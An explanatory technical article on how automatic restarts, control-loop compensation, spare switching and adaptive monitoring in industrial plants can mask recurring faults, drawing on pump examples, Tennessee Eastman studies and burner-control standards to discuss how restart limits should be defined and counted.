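# Limits on automatic restarts and self-repair in AI-controlled industrial plants

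## Automatic fault recovery in industrial plants

In automatic fault recovery, an industrial plant's controllers restore equipment after a fault without waiting for a person. Recovery actions include clearing a fault signal, restarting a stopped motor, switching to a spare machine and changing a setpoint, the target value for a temperature, pressure, level or flow. A recovery limit is a rule that stops these actions after a set number of them, or after a set amount of evidence that something is wrong, and leaves the equipment for a person to examine.

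Plants automate recovery mainly to save time. Nelson, in *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, a 1990 review of how digital systems survive faults, gives the usual measure of what they gain. Availability is the share of time for which a system works:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

Here MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to restore correct operation. Suppose a pump stops once every 1,000 hours of running. If a technician needs two hours to reach it and restart it, availability is 1,000 / 1,002, or 99.8%, and the plant loses about 17 hours of pumping a year. If a controller restarts the pump in one minute, the loss falls to about nine minutes a year. The calculation assumes that the restart returns the pump to correct operation. If the pump restarts with the same defect, that assumption is false, but the calculated availability is just as high.

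### A feed pump trips and restarts

For example, an electric pump might draw liquid from a tank and feed it to a distillation column. A sensor on the inlet pipe normally reads 1.5 bar (the figures here are illustrative). If the inlet pressure drops too far, the liquid begins to boil inside the pump, and the collapsing bubbles wear away the metal. The plant therefore has an alarm at 1.0 bar and an automatic stop at 0.6 bar.

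One night a pocket of gas enters the inlet pipe. The pressure reading falls to 0.9 bar and an alarm sounds in the control room. Ten seconds later the reading is 0.5 bar. The protective logic compares this with its setting and cuts the signal that holds closed the motor's contactor, the heavy switch that supplies the motor with power, so the pump stops. This automatic stop is called a trip.

The gas then escapes, and the inlet pressure climbs back above its normal value because nothing is drawing on the pipe. The pump still stays off, since the protective logic holds the trip until a reset clears it. The reset makes a start possible but moves no machinery. To restart the pump, the controller checks that the inlet valve is open and the pressure is adequate, then closes the contactor, and the motor comes up to speed. A valve on the outlet opens gradually until the flow is back at its setpoint.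 Two minutes after the trip, the column is running as before, and the event is recorded only in a few lines of a log.

Either a person or a controller can carry out the reset and the restart. A reset has only a modest effect, but who performs it matters more than that might suggest. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises in its guidance on control systems that trips should not reset themselves "unless adequate justification has been made". It treats interlocks differently. An interlock blocks a hazardous action, such as starting the pump against a closed inlet valve, and releases by itself once the valve opens. HSE also wants protective systems to indicate that a demand on them occurred and that the necessary actions followed, which at least leaves a record if the pump is soon running again. Some plants go further and use a lockout, which keeps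 the equipment stopped until an authorised person resets it.

The hardware that carries out a trip can fail. HSE describes a protective system as a chain of sensor, logic and actuator, and warns that the actuator is frequently the least reliable part. For the pump, the actuator is the contactor. HSE is wary of sending the trip signal through a programmable motor control centre, whose failures are hard to predict, and considers it normally practicable to wire the signal straight to the contactor.

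### Which layer overrides which

Several systems can act on the pump. The basic control system holds the flow at its setpoint in everyday operation. HSE notes in its overview of functional safety that companies normally design such systems for flexible operation and maximum production rather than to prevent accidents. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and final elements such as valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. Not every trip needs this system. If low inlet pressure would at worst ruin the pump, a simpler protective device may be enough, but if losing the feed could start a dangerous reaction, the trip is a safety function.

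The operator is the layer between the basic control system and the safety instrumented system, and can watch the alarms and take manual control. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* says that an alarm usually alerts the operator to a rising temperature or pressure first, and the safety instrumented system takes over if the operator cannot correct it. If a plant has an AI controller, it usually sits above the basic control system and sends it setpoints or valve positions.

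| Layer | What it can do to the pump | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control system | Holds the flow at its setpoint; starts and stops the motor | The operator, interlocks and the safety instrumented system |
| AI controller | Changes setpoints or valve positions; may request a restart | Fixed limits in the control system, the operator, interlocks and the safety instrumented system |
| Operator | Answers alarms, takes manual control, switches the AI controller off | Interlocks and the safety instrumented system |
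| Safety instrumented system | Stops the pump or closes valves at a dangerous limit | Only people following a formal override procedure |

The ranking works only if the layers are separate. HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system, because the failure of a shared sensor, power supply or cable could disable both. It estimates that an operator typically fails to take the correct action in one case out of ten, or one in a hundred where the design of alarms, instructions and training is exceptionally good. A plant may claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or roughly one in eleven years. HSE would have designers treat a control system failure as a possible cause of an accident, and not count the control system as a defence against that accident.

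HSE expresses the reliability of a protective function as a chance of failure on each demand if it acts no more than once a year, and as a failure rate per hour if it acts more often. A controller that keeps restarting a pump into the same fault can trigger the trip several times in one night, even though the plant may have justified that trip on the assumption that it would act no more than once a year. Restart logic therefore affects safety even where it is not part of the safety system. HSE makes the general point that designers should allow for any ordinary control failure that raises the demand on protection.

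### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

Whether a restart is the right response to a trip depends on how long the cause lasts. Engineers sort faults into three kinds by duration, and the pump can have any of them.

The pocket of gas was a transient fault because it went away and left nothing wrong with the equipment. Nelson writes that such faults often come from disturbances outside the system, last for a finite time and do not recur. *Design of Fault Tolerant Systems*, a set of university lectures by Dubrova, gives lightning as an example. Restarting is the correct response here because there is nothing to repair. If the plant sent a technician instead, it would lose two hours of production and the technician would find the pump in good order.

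Now suppose there was no gas and the problem is a loose wire at the pressure sensor. Vibration occasionally opens the circuit. Well-designed protection treats a lost signal as a reason to stop, so the pump trips. The wire then makes contact again, the reading returns to normal and the restart succeeds. This is an intermittent fault, a lasting defect that shows itself only some of the time. Tahoori (2016), in *Reliable Computing I*, also uses the example of a loose connection and contrasts it with a broken one, which leaves the circuit open all the time. Restarting is the wrong response to the loose wire because it restores the flow without fixing the defect. The pump may trip again in an hour or in a month, and the contact may be worse by then.

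A permanent fault is present all the time until someone repairs it. Nelson attributes such faults to failed components, physical damage and design errors. A burnt-out motor prevents a restart, but a pump with a clogged strainer can start again. The strainer, a mesh that keeps debris out of the pump, lowers the inlet pressure when clogged, but only while liquid is flowing through it. When the pump trips, the flow stops and the pressure recovers, so a controller that checks only the pressure reading will allow a reset. The pump then starts, the flow builds up, the pressure falls and the pump trips again. Each restart puts another surge of starting current through the motor and exposes the pump to another period of low pressure, without clearing the strainer.

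HSE's advice on sensing helps with some of these cases. It recommends detecting failures as directly as possible, for example by measuring cooling water flow instead of relying on a signal that the pump has stopped. A pressure sensor on each side of the strainer would reveal the clogging during the first run. But no plant can have sensors for every possible defect, and the loose wire is a defect in the sensing itself.

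According to Nelson, transient and intermittent faults occur more often than permanent ones and are harder to detect, since they may vanish after producing an error. Nelson was writing about digital electronics, and the proportions may well differ for pumps and pipework. The faults are still hard to detect in a plant, because after one trip and one successful restart, the gas pocket and the loose wire can produce identical logs.

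### AI controllers in working plants

Most automatic recovery relies on fixed logic such as timers, counters and start sequences. Learned controllers now run some real equipment too, but mostly for purposes other than recovery. The longest-running published case is at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. In early 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error, ran the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover. ENEOS and its supplier announced the controller's formal adoption the following year (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning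 in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

The ENEOS engineers kept the ranking of layers intact. They trained the controller on a simulator, then had operators review its recommendations and enter the accepted ones by hand for six months before giving it direct control. Rule-based limits constrain its outputs, the existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said that during the 35-day run, several operators saw the AI moving the valves in ways they had not thought of and telephoned to ask whether it was all right to stop it, even though they could override it themselves.

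In a second, larger installation, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learning agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents were connected to the existing control system so that they could use its safety functions. The published task at both Fadhili and Yokkaichi is to run a working process more steadily and with less energy. Neither company describes its AI resetting trips or restarting stopped machines. Other operators keep AI in an advisory role. Evonik reported in November 2026 that its software at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium recommends operating conditions, and a person makes the final decision.

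Fault handling is starting to move into live plants too. In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced a platform whose AI agents are meant to act on abnormal situations on the operator's behalf, after a live trial at Borouge International's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell reports that across several pilots, the platform made its predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms. The announcement does not include how many faults the agents handled alone or how many came back afterwards, which are the figures relevant to recovery limits.

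Research on language-model agents that plan a plant's recovery from a fault is still done largely in simulation. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) provides two simulated plants for such research. It notes that real plants still rely heavily on their operators when the prepared logic does not cover a fault.

A more capable controller may diagnose some faults that a timer cannot, but it still depends on the plant's instruments, and one successful restart is weak evidence that the cause of a trip is gone. A pump with a loose wire will trip again, while a pump that drew in a pocket of gas probably will not, so the difference appears only over repeated trips. Stopping for inspection after the first trip would lose most of the time that automatic recovery saves, but unlimited restarts would leave faults such as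 a loose wire or a clogged strainer in place until something broke. A plant therefore has to decide how many times a machine may restart itself before a person must inspect it.

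## How automatic recovery hides a recurring fault

Repeated trips should point to a defect, but automatic recovery can remove that evidence as fast as it builds up. This is called masking, where actions that remove the symptoms of a continuing fault also hide the fault. It can happen in four ways. A control loop can compensate for a fault until its valve or heater has no capacity left. A restart can clear both the symptom and the diagnostic evidence. A switch to a spare can use up redundancy without anyone noticing. A controller that adapts to recent data can start treating a degraded state as normal.

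### Compensation until the capacity runs out

A feedback loop compares a measurement with its setpoint and moves an actuator to reduce the difference. Suppose the water that cools a condenser becomes warmer. The process temperature starts to rise, the controller opens the cooling valve further, and the temperature returns to its setpoint. The water is still too warm, but the main sign of the problem is now the valve's position. If the water keeps warming, the controller keeps opening the valve until it is fully open. After that, the controller can't increase the flow, so any further warming of the water raises the process temperature.

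Researchers study this behaviour on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that the Eastman Chemical Company based on a real one. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. The simulation comes with 21 predefined faults. In fault 5, the cooling water entering the condenser suddenly becomes warmer and stays that way.

*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) follows the fault through a widely used set of data from the simulator. The data contain 41 sensor measurements and 11 signals that the control system adjusts, such as valve positions, all sampled every three minutes. The fault begins after eight hours and lasts for the remaining 40. At first, about 32 of the 52 variables swing up and down. The control system sends more water to the condenser, and about ten hours into the fault all 41 measurements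 are back where they started. Only the condenser cooling water flow stays high. For the last 30 hours, an operator who watched the temperatures, pressures and levels would find nothing wrong.

Software that monitors all 52 variables together may not help. One common method, principal component analysis (PCA), condenses many correlated variables into a few combined ones. A PCA monitor usually uses T², which measures how far the combined variables are from their usual values, and Q, which measures how much of the readings they leave unexplained. The study set its monitors to give false alarms on about 5% of samples in normal operation. A PCA monitor with 12 combined variables, using both statistics, flagged only 32.62% of the samples taken during fault 5.

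That figure is about what one would expect if the monitor largely stopped raising alarms when the measurements recovered. The fault lasted 800 samples, so 32.62% is 261 alarms. The first ten hours account for 200 of those samples. If the monitor raised an alarm on all 200, it raised 61 on the other 600, or about one in ten. An operator could easily mistake that drop for the end of the disturbance.

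Other statistics stay in alarm for as long as the fault lasts. A PCA monitor that keeps all 52 components is sensitive to small mismatches between variables that normally move together, and its T² flagged every sample. The study's neural network, which predicts each reading from earlier ones and flags large departures, also flagged every sample. Chiang and Braatz (2003), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, had already observed that control loops "can disguise the fault" by returning variables to their setpoints. They devised two measures that stay in alarm. Their modified distance compares each variable's recent behaviour with its history, and their causal dependency measure checks whether a cause and its effect still vary together as they used to.

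The table gives the share of samples that each monitor flagged. Fault 3 is a change in feed temperature that the control system compensates for immediately, so a monitor should ideally flag it no more often than normal operation.

| Monitor | Normal operation | Fault 3 | Fault 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 12 components | 5.0% | 7.0% | 32.6% |
| PCA with earlier readings included, 25 components | 5.0% | 6.1% | 34.5% |
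| PCA, all 52 components | 4.9% | 19.8% | 100% |
| Neural network | 4.8% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Modified distance | 2.6% | 11.0% | 99.4% |
| Causal dependency | 2.0% | 7.2% | 100% |

Fault 5 therefore seems to last ten hours or forty, depending on which statistic is used. A monitor that detects one fault can also miss a similar one. The 12-component monitor that missed most of fault 5 flagged 98.88% of the samples in fault 4, where the reactor's cooling water becomes warmer instead.

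Fault 5 never exhausts the cooling valve. The plant data in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) put the valve's normal opening at about 18%, with a maximum flow of 272.6 cubic metres an hour, so there is plenty in reserve. A fault that keeps growing would be another matter, because each further degree uses up more of the reserve than the last. The heat that the water carries away is

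heat removed = flow × heat capacity × (outlet temperature − inlet temperature)

Suppose that the water normally warms by 20°C in the condenser, that it always leaves at the same temperature, and that flow is proportional to valve opening. If the inlet water becomes 5°C warmer, the valve must open from 18% to 24% to remove the same heat. At 10°C warmer it must open to 36%, and at 15°C warmer to 72%. It is fully open when the inlet water is a little over 16°C warmer. The process temperature would stay at its setpoint until then, and the valve would move through the last quarter of its travel during less than 1.5°C of warming.

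### What a restart erases

A restart can leave almost no evidence of a fault, whereas compensation at least leaves the valve out of place. While the pump with the loose wire at its pressure sensor is stopped and the circuit is open, an electrician with a meter could find the break in minutes. By the next morning, the contact has closed again, the pump is running, and the electrician measures a sound circuit.

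Automatic restarts can also erase electronic evidence of a fault. When a pump stops for any reason, low flow and low outlet pressure follow within seconds, and each may raise its own alarm. Many protective systems hold a "first-out" indication, which marks the condition that came first, to separate the cause from the consequences, but a reset may clear it. Motor protection relays often store detailed readings from the moments around a trip, but their memory is limited and new events overwrite old ones, so the records of early trips can be lost if a pump restarts and trips often enough.

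Physical evidence also disappears when equipment stops, because a clogged strainer no longer causes a pressure drop without flow and an overheated motor cools. People also lose track of repeated trips. If a pump trips six times in a day covered by three crews, each crew may see only two trips and think little of them.

Uptime figures do not show that a fault keeps recurring. Suppose a pump trips six times a day and the controller has it running again two minutes after each trip. The pump is down for 12 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so its availability is 99.2%. A pump that trips once in ten days and waits two hours for a technician has the same availability.

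| Pump | Trips in ten days | Time to restore | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a technician | 1 | 2 hours | 99.2% |
| Restarts itself | 60 | 2 minutes | 99.2% |
| Restarts itself faster | 60 | 1 minute | 99.6% |
| Restarts itself, fault twice as frequent | 120 | 2 minutes | 98.3% |

Availability depends on the number of trips multiplied by their length, and automatic restart makes each stop very short. A manager with a 99% target would therefore see no problem with a pump that tripped seven times a day. Halving the restart time would improve the figure even if the pump tripped just as often. The damage from starting surges depends on the number of starts, which the availability figure does not show.

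### Spares that nobody knows are gone

Many plants install two pumps where one is enough. If pump A breaks down, the controller starts pump B, and the flow recovers before the process is much disturbed. The flow reading is the same with either pump, so the plant can lose its spare without a visible change in production.

How much this matters depends on how soon someone repairs pump A. Assume that a running pump breaks down once every 1,000 hours on average and is equally likely to do so at any moment. The chance that pump B fails within *t* hours is

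1 − e^(−*t*/1,000)

Even when the automatic switch to pump B works, the plant can lose pump B while pump A is still out of service. The chance is 2.4% if a crew hears about the switch and repairs pump A within 24 hours, but 51% if nobody finds out until an inspection 30 days later.

An idle spare can also fail without anyone noticing. A seized bearing in pump B causes no trouble until the controller tries to start it, so operators may believe they have two working pumps when they have had only one for months. Spare sensors on aircraft can fail unnoticed too. On Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 in 2005, a navigation unit was operating with one failed accelerometer, as its redundant design allowed. When a second accelerometer failed, a software error caused the unit to use the first one's false readings again.

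Switching pumps produces some useful evidence about the fault, if someone keeps a record of it. If pump A tripped because of its own loose wire, pump B should run without trouble. If the cause is a clogged strainer in an inlet pipe that both pumps share, pump B will soon trip too. A controller that only alternates between them will keep the flow going for a while, but it will spread the trips over both pumps, so neither looks especially bad.

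### A degraded state that becomes normal

Some monitoring software updates its idea of normal from recent data, so that a change of season or product does not set off alarms. This also lets a slow fault pass. Suppose a monitor calculates the usual position of a cooling valve each day as

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's position

and raises an alarm if the valve is more than 5 percentage points from the baseline. The condenser is fouling, and the valve has to open by another 0.2 points a day. The baseline follows it. The gap between them settles at 0.2 / 0.1, or 2 points, and the alarm never sounds. After 300 days the valve has gone from 18% open to 78%. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would have sounded after about 25 days.

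Similarly, if engineers retrain a learning controller on the past year's data, and the condenser was fouled for most of that year, the controller learns to treat a wide-open valve as normal. A controller that learns by trial and error is also rewarded for certain results, perhaps a steady product and low energy use. Unless the reward includes spare valve capacity, nothing in the training discourages the controller from using all of it.

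This argument rests more on how such systems work than on published plant cases. A result from the Tennessee Eastman simulation comes close, though it concerns a monitor that controls nothing and was trained only on healthy data. In fault 15, the condenser cooling water valve sticks. The neural network in *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* flagged 7.12% of the samples, against 4.75% in normal operation, so it barely distinguished a sticking valve from a healthy one. In the paper, this counts as a success because the control system compensates for the sticking, the operator has nothing to do, and needless alerts would make operators trust the monitor less.

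An operator on shift is better off without this alert, but a maintenance engineer would have good reason to want it. The valve that sticks in fault 15 has to open further in fault 5, and in a plant with both faults it might not be able to. The simulated runs last 40 hours after the fault begins, which is too short to show much about how a worn valve behaves over a year.

### Bainbridge's argument

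The worry that automatic recovery hides faults predates learning controllers. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what happens to human operators when a plant automates their work and leaves them to deal with whatever goes wrong. Bainbridge thought sudden, complete failures were fairly easy to notice but gradual ones were harder, because automatic control "can 'camouflage' system failure by controlling against the variable changes". The trend becomes visible only when the process is beyond control.

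Bainbridge had two reasons to doubt that an attentive operator would notice the valve creeping open. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect unlikely events, but an ordinary alarm on the controlled temperature cannot sound while the loop holds that temperature at its setpoint.

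Automatic control that hides a fault also makes it harder for an operator to take over later. Operators who control a process by hand build up a picture of its current state, and Bainbridge noted that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. An operator who first hears of a fault when the cooling valve is fully open doesn't have that picture and can't add more cooling.

Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should monitor variables for unusual movement as well as control them. She also concluded that designers should not aim for graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually, because it makes failures harder to detect, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable "but the ironies are still there". The review relied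 on published cases, so it could not establish how common the problems were.

### The case for compensation, and what it requires

A control engineer could reply that Bainbridge is describing a controller working as intended. Fault-tolerant control is meant to keep a process running acceptably despite a fault. In fault 5, a modest increase in flow compensates for a lasting change in cooling water temperature. Stopping the plant to make the problem obvious would lose production without cooling the water, and shutdowns and startups carry their own risks. If every compensated disturbance raised an alarm, operators would soon ignore the alarms that mattered.

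The reply is right about the process, but it does not answer Bainbridge's point, which is about what people can find out. A plant can keep its temperature steady and still show operators how much control action that takes. The 2019 neural network study recommends against alerts for disturbances that the control system absorbs completely, but it recommends telling operators about faults like fault 5, because a control signal is still outside its normal range after the measurements recover.

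Both positions can hold only if the plant records the controller's output as well as the controlled variable. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) does this in its Tennessee Eastman experiments, logging the position of the reactor's cooling valve along with the reactor pressure and product composition. It uses fault 4 to test whether a diagnostic method can recognise that a disturbance has not changed the plant's underlying behaviour.

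Controller output is only a command, though, and a sticking valve may not follow it. A separate measurement of valve position would show the difference. Recording likely outside causes also helps. If the cooling valve is unusually far open, the inlet water temperature can help an engineer tell whether the cause is a hot summer or a fouled condenser.

The other kinds of recovery need other records:

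| Recovery | What can look normal | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| A loop compensates | The controlled temperature, pressure, level or flow | Controller output, actual valve position and remaining capacity |
| A restart | Running status and availability | The time and first cause of every trip, the readings from before the reset, and the number of starts |
| A switch to a spare | Total flow | Which machine is running, why the other stopped, and whether it could start now |
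| A controller or monitor adapts | The difference from recent operation | The difference from a fixed baseline, taken when the equipment was in good condition, and the date of each retraining |

The timing of these records also matters. In fault 5, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the separator is the first reading to rise, and the 2019 study infers from this and the higher flow that the incoming water is too warm. Ten hours later, the temperature is back to normal. An engineer who looked only at the current values would see the higher flow but have to guess the cause.

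Bainbridge's remarks on vigilance suggest that people will not read the record reliably, so an automatic check has to compare it with a limit. For a control loop, the check could issue a warning when the valve has been more than 80% open for an hour. For restarts, the check requires a count, and someone first has to decide which events to include.

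## What counts as one restart

A limit of three restarts can stop a pump within minutes or let it run all night, depending on what the controller counts. Suppose the strainer on the feed pump's inlet is clogged, and the log for one night contains these events:

- 02:00: The pump trips on low inlet pressure.
- 02:01: The controller sends a reset, but the pressure has not recovered yet and the reset has no effect.
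- 02:02: A second reset clears the trip. The controller starts the pump, which trips again after 20 seconds.
- 02:04: The controller resets and starts the pump, which again trips after 20 seconds.
- 02:06: The controller resets and starts the pump. The flow reaches its setpoint, and the pump runs until it trips at 02:40.
- 02:42: The controller resets and starts the pump, which runs until morning.

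Now suppose that the controller must stop sending resets once its count reaches three.

| Event counted | Total by morning with no limit | When a limit of three stops the pump for good |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 4 | 02:04 |
| Reset commands | 5 | 02:04 |
| Starts of the motor | 4 | 02:40 |
| Returns to the flow setpoint | 2 | Never |

Returns to setpoint are a poor thing to count, because a pump that never got back to its setpoint could be restarted without limit. If resets are counted, the one at 02:01 used up a third of the allowance without moving any machinery. Trips are direct evidence of a defect, but a limit of three trips allows only two restarts, and the counter has to ignore the extra alarms that a single stop can raise. A count of starts includes every attempt, successful or not, and also tracks motor wear.

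### Repetition, restart and lockout in a burner control

Makers of burner controls have to define these events precisely, because each failed ignition can leave unburned fuel in the combustion chamber. The LME11.230 is a small model in Siemens's LME family of gas burner controls. When a thermostat calls for heat, the control runs a fan for at least 20 seconds to clear the chamber, switches on the ignition spark for about two seconds and then opens the fuel valve. If it detects no flame within a "safety time" of at most three seconds, it closes the valve.

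The fault table that Siemens (2024) publishes for the family assigns a response to each cause. The control may restart the burner, repeat the ignition sequence or go to lockout. The response also depends on the model:

| Cause | LME11 | LME2 | LME41.052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fails and returns | Restart | Restart | Restart |
| No flame by the end of the safety time | Up to 3 repetitions, then lockout | Lockout | Lockout |
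| Flame lost during operation | Up to 3 repetitions | Lockout | Repetition, no maximum given |
| Air pressure signal missing | Lockout | Lockout | Shutdown and restart |
| Flame signal during the purge | Lockout | Lockout | Lockout |

The limit of three repetitions applies only to two variants, the LME11 and the LME41.051, and only to missing flames. On a 230-volt model, the control shuts the burner down when the supply falls below about 165 volts and restarts it above about 175 volts, so a burner on an unreliable supply could restart many times without using any of its three repetitions.

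Siemens does not explain this sorting, but it matches the difference between transient and lasting faults. A power cut comes from outside the burner and leaves nothing to repair. A missing flame could mean a brief disturbance or a dirty fuel valve, so a few more attempts are reasonable. A flame signal during the purge, when no fuel should be burning, means a valve is leaking or the detector is giving a false signal. Either way, another ignition attempt could be dangerous.

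The LME41.052, a control for burners without fans, locks out at once if the flame goes out and does not relight within the safety time. But the table gives no maximum for successful relights, so an intermittent fault could keep the burner relighting without limit. The LME11 prevents this by counting successful relights too, and it has a separate blink code for too many losses of flame.

The name of the limit also varies between editions of the data sheet. An earlier English edition, *Gas burner controls LME* (2016), uses the heading "Limitation of repetitions", while the heading in the 2024 Turkish edition means "restart limitation". The rule is the same in both. A repetition and a restart both take the burner through its start-up sequence, but only a repetition uses up part of an allowance.

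### What the burner standard defines

Siemens lists the LME controls as tested and approved under EN 298, the European standard for automatic burner controls. The current edition, *Automatic burner control systems for burners and appliances* (2022), defines two ways of recovering a flame. In "recycling", the control shuts the burner down, then automatically repeats the full start-up sequence. In "ignition restoration", it switches the spark back on after the flame signal disappears, without completely interrupting the fuel supply. The diagrams in the previous edition, CEN's *Automatic burner control systems for burners and appliances* (2012), show recycling, ignition restoration and lockout as possible responses to a flame lost during operation.

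A counter that counts only full start-ups would miss ignition restoration, because the burner never completely stops. Ignition restoration is still a recovery action, and a burner that needs it 20 times a day has a fault.

Neither definition includes a maximum number of attempts. EN 298 leaves some functional characteristics to the standards for particular appliances, which can also override its requirements. Siemens lists controls with no repetitions, three repetitions and no stated maximum as approved under EN 298, so the standard evidently does not impose one number on all of them. The LME11's three repetitions are therefore specific to that control and its intended use, and an engineer should not apply the number to a pump as if it were a general safety rule.

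The standard also distinguishes two kinds of lockout. Only a manual reset can end a non-volatile lockout. A volatile lockout also ends when the power goes off and comes back, and it can end when a thermostat switches. A burner with a volatile lockout can thus start again without anyone pressing a button or any log showing a reset command, though a counter that registers starts would still record the start.

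### Counting failed attempts

A 120-kilowatt burner that fails to light can release fuel for three seconds before the valve closes, which amounts to 360 kilojoules, or roughly ten litres of natural gas. The failed attempt gives the plant no heat but is more hazardous than a successful one, so it makes little sense to leave it out of the count. EN 298 provides for an extra purge between a failed ignition and the next attempt.

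Counts of restart attempts can easily be off by one, depending on whether they include the first attempt. One burner manual's section on the *Restart function following firing failure* first describes "up to 3 attempts" and then a lockout after the fourth ignition attempt. Both statements can be true if "3 attempts" means three repeats after the first try, but a technician who reads only one of them could easily set or test the wrong limit.

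The settings of another Siemens control can mislead engineers in the same way. In *Basic Documentation LME39…* (2016), the stored number is the total number of attempts, so 2 allows one repetition, 3 allows two and 4 allows three. An engineer who enters 3 to get three repetitions gets two. The factory setting is 1, which allows no repetition. The same setting covers both failed ignition and loss of flame, although the two have different blink codes.

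A failed restart may also deserve more weight than a successful one. If a burner fails to light when the thermostat calls for heat, the Siemens LME11 control can try again up to three times. If the flame goes out during operation, the next attempt must produce a flame within the safety time, or the control locks out. A similar rule for a pump would allow several restarts after separate trips, but no more once the motor failed to come up to speed.

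Routine starts, however, don't belong in the count. The LME controls shut the burner down and restart it at least once every 24 hours, even if nothing is wrong, and a thermostat starts it many times a day. Siemens' *Oil burner controls LMO39... Series D* (2026) gives a design life of 250,000 start-ups for a related oil burner control, or about ten years of normal heating, which is about 68 start-ups a day. A counter that included routine starts along with recoveries would reach any sensible fault limit within hours. Routine starts still matter for wear, so a plant can keep a separate total of all starts.

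### Whether resets by people count

Burner manuals limit remote resets because a person in a control room has little more information than an automatic controller. A person at the burner can look at the flame, smell gas and notice a damaged cable. According to *User Manual LMS14* (2015), the Siemens LMS14 accepts five remote resets in 15 minutes, then refuses more until some of the earlier ones are over 15 minutes old. Switching the power off and on does not restore the allowance, but a reset at the unit itself does. The troubleshooting chapter *Problems* in a manual for Riello burners gives the same limit and attributes it to regulation.

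Regulators in the Canadian province of Manitoba are stricter. In a bulletin on the Manitoba Inspection and Technical Services' *Installation of Gas Fired Equipment* rules, they forbid installations where someone can reset a burner from out of sight after a flame failure, because repeated remote attempts at ignition may create a hazard. They also forbid interrupting the power supply to bypass the manual reset. Certified appliances of up to 400,000 BTU an hour (about 117 kilowatts) are exempt if a qualified person has installed them according to the current codes.

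A recovery limit should count a start after a remote reset the same way it counts an automatic start. Otherwise an operator who clears the same trip from a screen every half hour can hide a fault just as an automatic restart timer can. This matters even more if an AI controller can use the operator's screen or the screen's software connection, because the controller's resets could then be logged as human decisions.

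Starts that a person orders at the machine should count too. The motor undergoes the same surge whether a person or the AI starts it, and the next shift needs to know how many times it has already been started. The person's inspection may justify clearing the count and allowing more restarts, but the log should still show the start.

### What shows that a restart worked

A Siemens LME burner control detects a flame by the tiny current that passes through it. The control registers a flame at 1.5 microamperes, but Siemens specifies 3 microamperes for reliable operation. Below about 5 microamperes, a green lamp flashes to indicate a poor flame. The control therefore counts a relight at 2 microamperes as a successful restart, although the flame signal is too weak for reliable operation.

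A pump has similar stages. A closed contactor shows that the motor has power, a speed reading shows that it is turning, and a flow reading shows that the pump is moving liquid. None of these shows that the strainer is clean. In the log above, the pump that started at 02:06 reached full flow and still tripped 34 minutes later.

The "proving period" in EN 298 is useful here. On some burners, a small pilot flame lights first, and the control waits to confirm that it is stable before opening the main fuel valve. A plant could likewise count a pump's restart as successful only after the pump has run at normal flow for a set time with its inlet pressure in the normal range. That time has to be longer than the defect usually takes to reappear, which for the pump in the log means more than 34 minutes. No practical proving period is long enough to rule out a fault that appears once a month, such as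 a loose wire.

A successful reset is even weaker evidence, since some controls will clear a lockout while the fault is still present. For faults inside the burner control, EN 298 accepts lockout as a response only if the control locks out again when someone resets it with the same fault present. The LMS14 keeps its lockout in permanent memory, so a power cut does not clear it even if the original error has gone (see its section on *Lockout/local reset*).

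These cases support a single definition for both pumps and burners. One restart is one command that energises equipment after an unplanned stop or a failed start, whoever gives the command and whether or not the equipment then runs properly. The count goes up when the command is given. The record should include the outcome, but a successful restart stays in the count, because otherwise a pump with an intermittent fault would always appear to be on its first restart.

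By this definition, the pump in the log had four restarts. An LME11 that failed to light and used all its repetitions had three, because its first attempt was a response to a call for heat, not to a fault.

### Which equipment the count covers

The simplest method counts restarts separately for each machine, but it fails if two machines take turns. Suppose that pumps A and B share the clogged strainer, and that each is allowed three restarts an hour. Pump A trips at midnight and the controller starts pump B. Pump B trips 12 minutes later, the controller starts pump A, and the cycle repeats. Each pump starts only once every 24 minutes, so neither exceeds its limit, but the controller makes 120 starts in a day.

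A combined restart count for the two pumps would have reached three at 00:24. After the next trip, at 00:36, the controller would have had to leave both pumps off and call someone. The delay would have been 36 minutes instead of a day or more.

A count for the process function covers more than a count for the pair. The function here is to feed the column, and a controller might also do that by opening a bypass from another tank or starting a third pump in a different building. Counting all these recoveries together prevents the controller from avoiding the limit by switching to new equipment. However, unrelated transient faults also add to the total, so a pocket of gas in pump A and a brief power dip at pump B could use up most of the allowance and lead to a false escalation.

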